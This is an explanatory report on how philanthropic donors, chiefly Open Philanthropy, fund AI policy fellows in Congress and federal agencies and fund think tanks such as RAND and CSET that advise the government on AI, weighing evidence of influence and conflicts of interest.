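The agency, the employer and the fellow must sign a written agreement before the work starts. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, expects the agreement to cover the goals of the assignment and the conflict-of-interest laws that apply.

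This procedure does not require anyone to examine the nonprofit's donors. The documents listed in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* are the organisation's articles, bylaws, proof of tax status and other evidence that it does qualifying work. A nonprofit with a single wealthy backer could therefore qualify as easily as one with thousands of small donors.

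The conflict-of-interest rules have a similar gap. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, assignees may not take part in a matter in which they, their family or an organisation they are connected with has a financial interest. This restriction does not cover a donor who funds the fellow's employer and wants stricter AI rules but would make no money from them.

OPM also advises that whichever organisation benefits more from an assignment should pay more of its cost, unless it lacks the resources. Under that advice, a nonprofit should pay the whole cost only if it is the main beneficiary or the agency cannot afford its share. CAISI, with its $10 million appropriation, could plausibly claim that it cannot afford its share.

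OPM also warns that agencies should not use the programme "to facilitate career changes" or offer permanent jobs to people assigned to them, but Horizon exists largely to help people change careers, and it celebrates those who stay. It is also unclear how someone whose Horizon salary begins with the placement could already have held a career position at Horizon for 90 days. Horizon may use a different legal basis for some placements, or partner organisations may employ the fellows, as Open Philanthropy planned for some of the first class. Horizon's public notice does not specify the arrangement. Horizon and its hosts would need to clarify it, and the apparent mismatch is not evidence of a breach.

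### The law for Congress

Politico wrote that the 1970 Act lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government", and the Washington Examiner repeated the claim two years later. The text of the statute does not support the part about Capitol Hill. The Act applies to a "Federal agency", defined as an executive agency, a military department, a federal court or one of several named bodies. A few of those bodies belong to Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but the list does not include the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices.

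The Act does not cover fellows in congressional offices unless OPM has added those offices as "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, and a senator's personal office is not much like the Library of Congress, which the Act does cover. The criminal ban on outside pay, section 209, does not apply to these fellows either, because it covers only the executive branch, independent agencies and the District of Columbia.

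### Older fellowships

Outside funding for congressional staff is much older than the dispute about AI. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, runs a well-known fellowship that places scientists in government. In 2019, a hundred congressional offices were interested in its thirty congressional fellows.

TechCongress, which does the same for technologists, has placed 140 people in eleven years and added sixteen more in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Travis Moore started it after six years working for a Democratic House member, during which he struggled to find experts on complicated technology questions. He modeled it on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's health policy fellowship, which brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year.

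TechCongress fellows do legislative work. Victoria Houed, who joined the Speaker's office, worked on a broadband bill and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. Lars Erik Schonander came from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and helped a Senate committee draft proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar research programme for small businesses. About two-thirds of alumni go into public service or nonprofits.

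Zwetsloot and Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, both pointed to AAAS and TechCongress when Politico asked about conflicts of interest. The Robert Wood Johnson programme would have been a better comparison, because that foundation also pays for fellows who work on a subject in which it has strong interests. These precedents show that Congress has long accepted fellows paid from outside, but they do not settle whether it should accept them from every donor.

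### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

In March 2022, shortly before Horizon became well known, Politico reported on links between the White House science office (OSTP) and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. More than a dozen OSTP employees had been associates of Schmidt, and his philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid two salaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden’s Science and Technology Office*. The office's former general counsel said that its attempts to have Schmidt Futures pay for staff had raised serious ethical concerns.

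*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for the privacy group EPIC, notes that one of the two salaries went to Marc Aidinoff, who later became the office's chief of staff.

In a second report, in December 2022, Politico said that Schmidt had helped to fund the salaries of more than two dozen Biden administration officials. The money went through the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit. Grassley (2023), the Republican senator from Iowa, explained in a letter to OSTP's director that Schmidt Futures, a limited liability company, reportedly could not fund positions directly under the 1970 Act, but FAS could. Schmidt Futures was one of more than twenty backers of the FAS programme, yet White House officials sometimes treated the two organisations as interchangeable. In an internal email from August 2021, an OSTP official wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt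 Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff, who would join as an FAS fellow.

Grassley was mainly concerned that Schmidt had invested in several AI companies while helping to pay people in the office that advises the president on technology. He asked for a list of everyone working at OSTP under the Act, their written agreements, and the office's communications with FAS and Schmidt Futures. No published reply is readily available. Schmidt's spokesperson said Schmidt had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements", according to The Washington Times (2022).

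That defence may well be true, but it doesn't answer Grassley, because the requirements are so light. The email is stronger evidence because it shows officials arranging a salary with a particular donor in mind, even though the fellow's formal employer was a nonprofit with many donors. No comparable document about Horizon has become public.

### Should fellows work on their funder's issues?

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He also said they should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. He thought the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", given Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

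Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals or send fellows to particular offices, and that it includes people with a range of views on whether AI could cause human extinction. Horizon also refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it hosted the programme, and he called the idea of a financial motive "misguided".

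Stretton's rule would be hard to apply as he stated it. Donors rarely pay for experts on subjects they don't care about, so Horizon's AI fellows could not work on AI, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's fellows could not work on health. His description of the fellows as industry staff is also too broad. Some have worked for AI companies, but Horizon is not an AI company, and Zwetsloot says that former employees are sometimes among the companies' sharper critics.

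A narrower rule would be more practical. For example, if a funder is publicly asking Congress for AI licensing, an office could keep fellows paid by that funder off the licensing bill but let them work on research budgets or chip exports. The office would lose some expertise, but the rule would address the clearest conflicts of interest.

The replies from Horizon and Open Philanthropy also leave out an important part of the objection. A donor can affect policy without instructing fellows, by funding more people who already share its view of the subject and letting them work honestly for whoever hires them. How likely this is depends heavily on how Horizon selects its fellows.

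David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He thought paying the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the ties to Open Philanthropy and effective altruism. He compared the arrangement to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby group, using a seemingly independent foundation to fund foreign policy experts for congressional offices.

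Horizon publishes its fellows' names and biographies, and Open Philanthropy had advertised the original programme under its own name. But when Politico asked in 2023, Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not give a total beyond the first $3 million. Skaggs was therefore right that the public lacked full information about the funding, whatever the reason. His remedy is also much less disruptive than Stretton's, since an office could keep its fellow and publish who paid.

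### The 2022 notice

The best evidence on how fellows are selected is an Open Philanthropy document about the fellowship, last updated in August 2022. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy used it to invite people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. Open Philanthropy also wrote that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to share a particular worldview. By the time of Politico's report, the wording about catastrophic risks no longer appeared on Horizon's page on the fellowship.

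Spokespeople for both organisations said in 2023 that neither screened candidates for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. The notice does not contradict them, since someone can be interested in catastrophic risk and think it very unlikely. But people who share a funder's interest in a danger are more likely than others to take it seriously, and a notice like this one encourages them to apply. The earlier call, from 2021, had a similar slant. It was for people with an interest in the long-term effects of AI and biosecurity, or with relevant experience or expertise, and applicants were asked for a statement of motivation.

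The 2021 call also complicates Levine's account of Open Philanthropy's role. According to the call, outside advisers would "help us review and evaluate applications", and extending a fellowship would need Open Philanthropy's agreement. Levine's account can still be accurate if "us" meant Zwetsloot's team, who were consultants to Open Philanthropy. But the programme was Open Philanthropy's at that stage, and "independent" describes it poorly.

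This is good evidence that the first classes leaned towards the funder's worldview, but weak evidence about later ones. The 2027 notice has no such language and lists expertise, ability and an interest in public service as criteria. According to the Washington Examiner, some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI and against heavy regulation. No survey of fellows' opinions is readily available, so nobody outside Horizon can say how common such sceptics are.

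### What fellows have done to legislation

There is clear evidence that fellows work on legislation, but very little that they have changed it. Before the programme began, Open Philanthropy listed "drafting legislation" among the duties of congressional fellows. In September 2023, at least two Horizon fellows attended the closed Senate forum where technology executives and researchers discussed AI with senators.

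The offices that answered Politico's questions played down their fellows' influence:

- Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator decides policy and that the fellow always works under senior staff.
- Young's office said that its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had only limited involvement in AI policy.
- The House Science Committee said that its fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's own priorities.
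- An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked mostly on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act.

Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with his licensing plan. Offices have good reason to present their members as in charge, so their statements are not strong evidence that fellows lack influence.

The Washington Examiner suggested a link to a more recent bill, the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced it in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the GAIN AI Act.

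That is weak evidence, because security hawks in Congress want the same limits for their own reasons. A profile on Horizon's website offers more direct evidence, crediting a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with work "supporting export controls". But this shows only that a fellow worked on a policy many effective altruists favour, and the committee may have wanted the policy anyway. To measure the effect properly, a researcher would need to compare similar offices with and without fellows, and no such comparison is readily available.

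### Expansion in 2026, and the case for hiring directly

Horizon now runs programs beyond its original fellowship. In the summer of 2026 it recruited for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced people to executive branch offices as quickly as possible to work on AI security, according to its notice on Opportunity Desk. Horizon chooses the subject of this fellowship before it finds a host, which gives it more influence than it has in the ordinary fellowship. Its Career Accelerator, started in April 2025, offers mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 per person to people seeking work in AI policy. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* gives a target of 100 to 150 participants a year.

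Conservatives have begun to set up their own fellowships. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for people who already work in Congress or the administration, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The sponsor's influence on these fellows therefore comes from teaching them. Samuel Hammond, who directs the foundation's AI policy work, says that technical talent is scarce in Washington generally and "especially on the right".

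The best argument for outside fellows is that congressional offices without their own experts depend on briefings from companies with a direct stake in the rules, which may be worse than relying on fellows. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, and Google spent $16.5 million. Zwetsloot made this argument to Politico, but added that permanent government staff would be even better and that he hoped fellowships would one day be unnecessary.

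Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, broadly favours private fellowships but asks why Congress relies on them for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Congress used to have its own experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it abolished in the 1990s. Over 23 years the office produced about 750 reports for congressional committees, under a politically balanced board. It cost $22 million a year when it closed, and Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, thinks an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million. The Government Accountability Office has built up a science and technology team of more than 100 people since 2019, which Kosar considers "better than nothing". He says Congress could fund such bodies at whatever level it liked, but few politicians want to tell voters that it needs more staff.

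## Grants to research organisations that advise the government

Officials often turn to think tanks for technical advice that their own staff cannot give. Donors who help fund these organisations can influence that advice without funding staff in government offices. Open Philanthropy gave well over $100 million to two that advise the US government on AI: the RAND Corporation, which has worked on public policy since 1948, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It also supported the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank on defence and foreign policy.

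### How a grant becomes advice

A small grant from 2014, unrelated to AI, illustrates the process. In May of that year, Vermont's governor signed a law requiring a state official to report on the consequences of legalising marijuana, but the law provided no money. The official found $20,000. Beau Kilmer, a drug policy researcher at RAND, thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000 and had failed to get the rest from other foundations. In July, Good Ventures gave the missing $103,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*.

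The law had already set the question, so the grant mainly determined who would answer it. Without the money, Vermont would have used cheaper and presumably less experienced researchers. Good Ventures openly gave "the potential for influencing the policy in Vermont and beyond" as one of its motives. It was already interested in drug policy reform, and another of its grantees had told it about the opportunity. Open Philanthropy wrote up the grant after the report was finished but had not tried to measure the report's effect on policy.

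A donor can pay for advice on federal AI policy that no official has asked for. RAND uses philanthropy for questions that are "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients, which include dozens of federal agencies. A donor who funds work on a new subject is largely paying for researchers. They publish reports and testify at hearings, so anyone can check those recommendations. They may also brief government staff in private or supply draft text for a bill or an order, and the public may learn of that only through a leak or a records request. The donor need not be involved in any of these steps.

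### The main grants

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million | Launching the centre |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Further support |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training, research fund |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, graduate school, China research centre, research fund |
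| RAND | July 2024 | $2.5 million | Training, research fund |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Same four uses as in October 2023 |
| RAND | September 2025 | $10 million | AI evaluation and testing |

Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, made the CSET grants and the two from spring 2023 widely known. Information on the later grants comes from the funders' own pages, such as Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024), and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). Information on the evaluation and testing grant comes instead from Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), a copy of the funder's data.

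The RAND grants in the table add up to $41 million, but the table is incomplete. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a summary of tax filings, records nine grants from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024, totalling $39.3 million. That is about $11 million more than the table shows for those two years, though some of the difference may have paid for work on other subjects.

Critics have also used different totals for 2023. Politico's figure of more than $15 million combines the April and May grants. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, later used $16 million, which matches the April and October grants and leaves out the May grant for biosecurity. The three grants total $26 million.

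Not all of this money paid for research on AI. Open Philanthropy described the April grant as a gift for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and he divided it between a training programme and a fund for research that policymakers need. Politico described the grant as money to research "potential risks from advanced AI", but that phrase is the name of Open Philanthropy's programme area. Matheny had the same discretion over the next four gifts. According to Open Philanthropy, he also used the October gift to support RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies.

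A gift of this kind depends mostly on the funder's judgement of the person who will spend it. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was impressed by Matheny's earlier work, which included founding CSET with Open Philanthropy's money. If it trusted him to choose well, it did not need to specify what RAND should study. Politico called him a "luminary" of effective altruism, so the funder had reason to expect that he would take catastrophic risks seriously.

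CSET depended on Open Philanthropy far more than RAND did. The $97 million it received from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021 was almost all of its funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In October 2023, CSET spokesperson Tessa Baker still called Open Philanthropy its largest donor. RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue a year into Matheny's presidency, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*. Grantable records gifts to RAND from Good Ventures averaging just under $20 million a year, less than 6 percent of that revenue.

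The gifts were probably more important than that percentage suggests. Most of RAND's income comes from clients who commission research on particular questions, whereas Matheny could spend much of this money on whatever he thought mattered. Good Ventures also supplied almost four-fifths of the $50 million in philanthropic grants that Grantable records for RAND between 2020 and 2024. RAND could easily survive the loss of this donor, but its work on AI risk might shrink a great deal.

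The amounts for CNAS are harder to establish. Politico reported several grants for work on the dangers of advanced AI, including one in 2020 specifically for Paul Scharre, a prominent researcher there. A CNAS spokesperson said the think tank takes no institutional positions on policy and accepts money from a broad range of sources for purposes that fit its mission.

Some newer money comes from outside the effective altruism movement. In April 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) publicised $10 million in exploratory grants on the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The grantees included RAND, Georgetown University and the AI Now Institute, which Omidyar and Humanity AI also support. But Hewlett spread the money over at least thirteen organisations and gave the major grants to Stanford's Hoover Institution and a security institute at Vanderbilt University. The grants therefore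 do little to offset what Open Philanthropy had given.

### From CSET to the White House

A grant can also affect government when people leave the organisation it helped build for government jobs. Matheny held senior technology and security posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Documents the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that he brought in Benjamin Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with the administration's AI policy. He did so under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the 1970 law that also covers many outside fellows.

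While Buchanan worked in the White House, Georgetown continued to pay his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers therefore funded his time there, which they do not do for Horizon fellows. Open Philanthropy had earlier funded the centre where Matheny and Buchanan both worked.

Buchanan later helped design the limits on exports of advanced chips to China. He told the Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that a tie to CSET does not mean the centre or its donors dictated anyone's opinions. The Examiner's documents are good evidence of how Buchanan got the job, but they do not show that a donor asked for the chip policy.

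### RAND's licensing proposal

On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed several people at the Omidyar Network about a plan to license developers of advanced AI. Politico, which obtained the email, described him as a well-known effective altruist. Alstott attached a detailed proposal that would "constrain the proliferation" of such systems and said he had already shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". He stressed that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet".

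RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was not final. That is a reasonable explanation for not publishing the draft, but it was evidently ready enough to show to about forty congressional staff.

This is clear evidence that a researcher at a grantee organisation privately promoted a specific policy in Congress, but much weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for that policy. The $5.5 million grant dates from the same month, and the proposal was already detailed by 19 April, so it had probably been in preparation before the money could have had much effect. Alstott had also worked on these subjects with Matheny in the Biden White House.

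RAND's researchers made similar arguments in public. Matheny testified to the House Science Committee on 22 June 2023, and Politico reported that he recommended licensing there and in the Washington Post. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five witnesses, including Matheny and Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director. Both men led organisations with large grants from the same donor. The other three witnesses were a venture capitalist, the chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face and Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher then at Harvard.

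Alstott and Murdick testified before a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee in September. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

### Executive Order 14110

The clearest claim that RAND shaped federal policy is about Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4 directed NIST to develop safety standards for AI and required companies working on the most powerful general-purpose models to give the government information about training and safety test results. This reporting requirement was weaker than the licences Alstott and Matheny wanted.

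Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out his case in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He relied mainly on a Politico article from December 2023. Cruz wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND helped the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson had then described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico had reported that Alstott and other RAND staff provided "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4.

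RAND contributed, according to all of these accounts, but they differ on how much. This matters because officials can ignore or rewrite a recommendation, while draft text may go into an order almost unchanged. Comparing RAND's drafts with the signed order would settle much of the disagreement, but Cruz's letter reproduces none of the drafts.

As further evidence, Cruz said that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's September testimony. He did not list the six or show where each appears in the order. Even an exact match could have several explanations. Officials may have taken the ideas from RAND, or Alstott may have recommended measures he knew the White House was already considering, since he testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order.

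The letter is an opponent's account, and some of its claims are wrong or overstated. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also cited RAND's contracts with the Department of Homeland Security for research on misinformation as proof of involvement in censorship. The department commissioned that work itself, so the contracts are not evidence about private donors.

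No public evidence shows that Open Philanthropy asked for any provision of the order or that its money bought one. It had given RAND more than $15 million by the summer of 2023, and it gave another $10.5 million in the month Biden signed the order. The grants probably gave Matheny and Alstott more staff and time to develop their ideas. But both had worked in Biden's White House before they joined RAND, and officials might have consulted them even without the grants.

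### What RAND's safeguards cover

Hiday told Politico that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes", and that Open Philanthropy's money had not affected RAND's AI recommendations. RAND's *How We Are Funded* says its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever the sponsor is. RAND publishes its financial statements and a list of funders, and says its quality checks apply to all its research. It also reviewed whether Matheny's seat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could create a conflict of interest, and Hiday called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

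These protections are useful for a published report, but Alstott's proposal was expressly not a RAND report. It is unclear whether the quality checks applied to it, or to the text that RAND staff reportedly sent the White House. Private advice of this kind probably affects policy more directly than most publications do, and outsiders have less chance to correct it.

RAND's assurance also covers only analysis and outcomes, not the choice of subject. A donor can pay RAND to study how terrorists might use AI to make a biological weapon, while another subject may go unstudied because no one pays for it. Every report could be sound, and the work as a whole could still reflect what the donor considered important. Hiday answered that analysts can and should study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote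 the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought this was too optimistic because, in his view, Congress has a very short attention span for technology.

### The House Science Committee's letter to NIST

The 2023 order also led to a dispute over public money for outside research. On 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed it, NIST staff told House Science Committee staff that the agency planned to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. The committee's Republican spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, said that NIST had apparently held no competition and published no notice of the opportunity. NIST did not mention the plan at a public listening session on its new AI Safety Institute on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. Politico reported this timeline in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

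On 14 December six members of the committee, three Republicans and three Democrats, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, to ask for a briefing on how the institute would operate and spend its funds. They included the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who later wrote the bill to put CAISI into law.

The members criticised the lack of openness, the failure to announce a competition, and the quality of the research. They wrote that findings in AI safety are "often self-referential" and lack the improvement that comes from responding to expert criticism. They complained that outside groups hid behind secrecy and failed to provide evidence for their claims, and that the field disagreed even about its definitions. They also warned that good tests for AI models could take years to develop, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie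 Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). The members asked NIST to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as other recipients of federal research money.

Democrats signed the letter, and none of its criticisms were about left-wing donors. It did not name the two groups that NIST had in mind. RAND appeared only in the footnotes, where the members cited its report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

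The link to Open Philanthropy came from Politico's reporting. An AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company told Politico that RAND was one of the two groups, and that members and staff were concerned about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy and RAND's growing focus on existential risk. Both spoke anonymously, and the policy specialist's employer had its own interest in AI rules. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was involved, Lofgren's spokesperson declined to comment, and RAND did not answer questions about a partnership. The other group has not been publicly identified.

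NIST therefore probably planned to fund RAND. It is less clear whether the committee was also objecting to the donor's worldview. Chowdhury, who had testified alongside Matheny in June, connected the two complaints. She told Politico that people were wrapping "ideological and political perspectives" in scientific language to control what "AI governance" means, by deciding what is most important to measure. On that view, demanding better measurement is also a way to limit a funder's influence, because researchers with a different worldview can repeat a test and dispute the result.

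A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions, but would not say whether NIST staff had told the committee about RAND on 2 November. The committee's pressure seems to have worked, since NIST had apparently not planned a competition six weeks earlier.

Later awards went to other organisations. In September 2024 NIST gave Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a research centre on testing AI systems, through an existing grant programme for measurement science. In December 2025 it announced $20 million for two centres with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, according to King & Spalding's *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance U.S. Manufacturing Productivity* (2026). One deals with AI in manufacturing and the other with protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

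Neither award is clearly a replacement for the 2023 plan. The Carnegie Mellon centre supports a different part of NIST from the safety institute, although its subject is close to what the committee had asked for. NIST presented the MITRE centres as part of the Trump administration's plan for AI innovation. RAND's fiscal 2025 list of funders that paid for at least $100,000 of active projects includes only one Commerce Department agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. NIST was therefore not paying RAND for work on that scale that year, but it may have paid for a smaller or earlier project.

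### Do funders change what think tanks conclude?

A donor might affect a think tank's conclusions by making researchers afraid of losing their funding or, as with fellows, by paying for people who already share the donor's views. RAND's guidelines are aimed at the first problem and offer little protection against the second.

RAND has published unfavourable findings about a project supported by a major philanthropist. Its 2018 study of more than 500 pages found that a teaching initiative backed by the Gates Foundation had failed to improve graduation rates, teachers' effectiveness or the retention of the best teachers, according to *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners*.

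That is a point in RAND's favour, but work on catastrophic AI risk is a harder test of independence. Graduation rates are on record, so a researcher who wanted to please the foundation would have had to explain them away, but there are no comparable records for a disaster that has not happened. Estimates of its likelihood depend more on the researcher's own judgement, so the donor's choice of whom to fund matters more.

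There is also some evidence that researchers are afraid to speak openly. A researcher on AI and biosecurity in Washington told Politico that constant repetition was pushing lawmakers to focus on existential risk, and that people had skipped the question of whether the risk was real. According to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, the researcher asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding. One person's account doesn't show how common this worry is. But people who share it have good reason to keep quiet, so public criticism from grantees would be a poor measure of how free they feel to speak.

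Baker said that CSET has "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasise the harm AI does now. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said that many of its AI policy grantees do not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. Both had an interest in presenting the grantees as independent, but readers can easily check their claims against what the grantees publish.

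Such a test would have to compare researchers' recommendations before and after a grant, and compare those researchers with similar experts who did not receive one. A change that follows a grant was not necessarily caused by it. Scharre has advocated licensing advanced AI since his 2020 grant, for example, but ChatGPT was also released in those years, and many people without a grant from Open Philanthropy changed their minds about AI after using it.

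## The charge that the funders lean left

The House Science Committee's complaint about RAND mainly concerned research quality, and Democrats signed it. Critics on the right more often complain that Democratic donors fund the AI safety movement and that its calls for regulation are left-wing politics in technical language.

### Who makes the charge

The best-known version of the charge comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. According to Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025), he wrote on X in November 2025 that Americans distrust AI because of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that effective altruist billionaires had funded with $1 billion. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict AI rules or a halt to development. She traces much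 of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, and calls the movement "top down" rather than grassroots.

Those maps concern worldview and the concentration of money more than party. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, made the partisan case in *The $43 Billion Machine* (2026). The group describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with the AI company Anthropic, and claims that 99.8 percent of the network's $611 million in political giving went to Democrats. In May 2026 the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, found money from left-leaning foundations behind groups that advise Anthropic on elections (Lucas, *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, 2026).

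That autumn, The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. By then the administration had joined the criticism. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September, according to Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). Trump wrote that the people warning about AI were the same people who had warned about climate change, as Mother Jones reported in *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026).

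Put as strongly as possible, the charge makes four claims:

1. The main donor supports only Democrats.
2. His money goes to groups whose staff share his politics.
3. Those groups ask for left-wing policies.
4. Officials adopt the policies, so a Democratic donor gets to shape federal rules that no voter chose.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The catastrophic-risk funders, whom most of these critics target, also need to be considered separately from Ford, Omidyar and the other public-interest funders.

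### Party giving

Bull Moose counts $135 million in political donations from Moskovitz, all of it to Democrats. Campaigns and political action committees must report their larger donors to the Federal Election Commission, so anyone can check such a figure, but the group's summary does not list the donations it counted. Lucas cites a Financial Times report that Moskovitz gave $38 million to Future Forward, a committee that supported Kamala Harris in 2024. That would be more than a quarter of the Bull Moose figure. A complete independent tally is not readily available, but there is little doubt that the biggest funder of AI safety work is a committed Democrat.

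The $611 million figure is much less useful. Moskovitz accounts for only 22 percent of it. The rest comes from a mixed group that includes LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and the result depends heavily on who is counted. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, an attack on the movement from the left, counts Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among the billionaires who have embraced and funded parts of it. Musk put at least $250 million into Trump's 2024 campaign, according to The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*. Adding that sum would cut the Democratic share from 99.8 percent to about 71 percent. Musk is not a typical effective altruist, but a fair count would need a membership rule chosen before the money is added up.

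Party donations can't show the political leanings of Tallinn, the other large individual donor. He is Estonian, and US law bars foreign citizens from donating to American candidates unless they are permanent residents.

### Who gets the grants

The best evidence on how a donor's politics affect grants comes from Open Philanthropy itself. Around the end of 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, whose team there handled AI governance and policy, wrote that reducing catastrophic AI risk through public policy is "not an inherently liberal or conservative goal". He said almost all the US work his team funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. But he conceded that most people in the field were personally left of centre and had more contacts on that side, so he thought work with conservative audiences was especially urgent and neglected.

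A reader then asked whether Good Ventures would fund such work. Muehlhauser answered that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI, though the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift. He said his team regularly recommended such projects to other donors. He saw a shortage of promising projects rather than money, because he said millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, were available for them.

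A critic within the movement still thought that Good Ventures' reluctance would discourage people from working with the right because, as Muehlhauser acknowledged, the other donors turn down most of what Open Philanthropy recommends.

This exchange supports the charge better than any of the network maps. It shows that the main donor's preferences limit which conservative projects he will pay for. It does not show that he refuses to fund work with Republicans, and Muehlhauser cited the Horizon fellowship as a Good Ventures grantee that regularly works with them.

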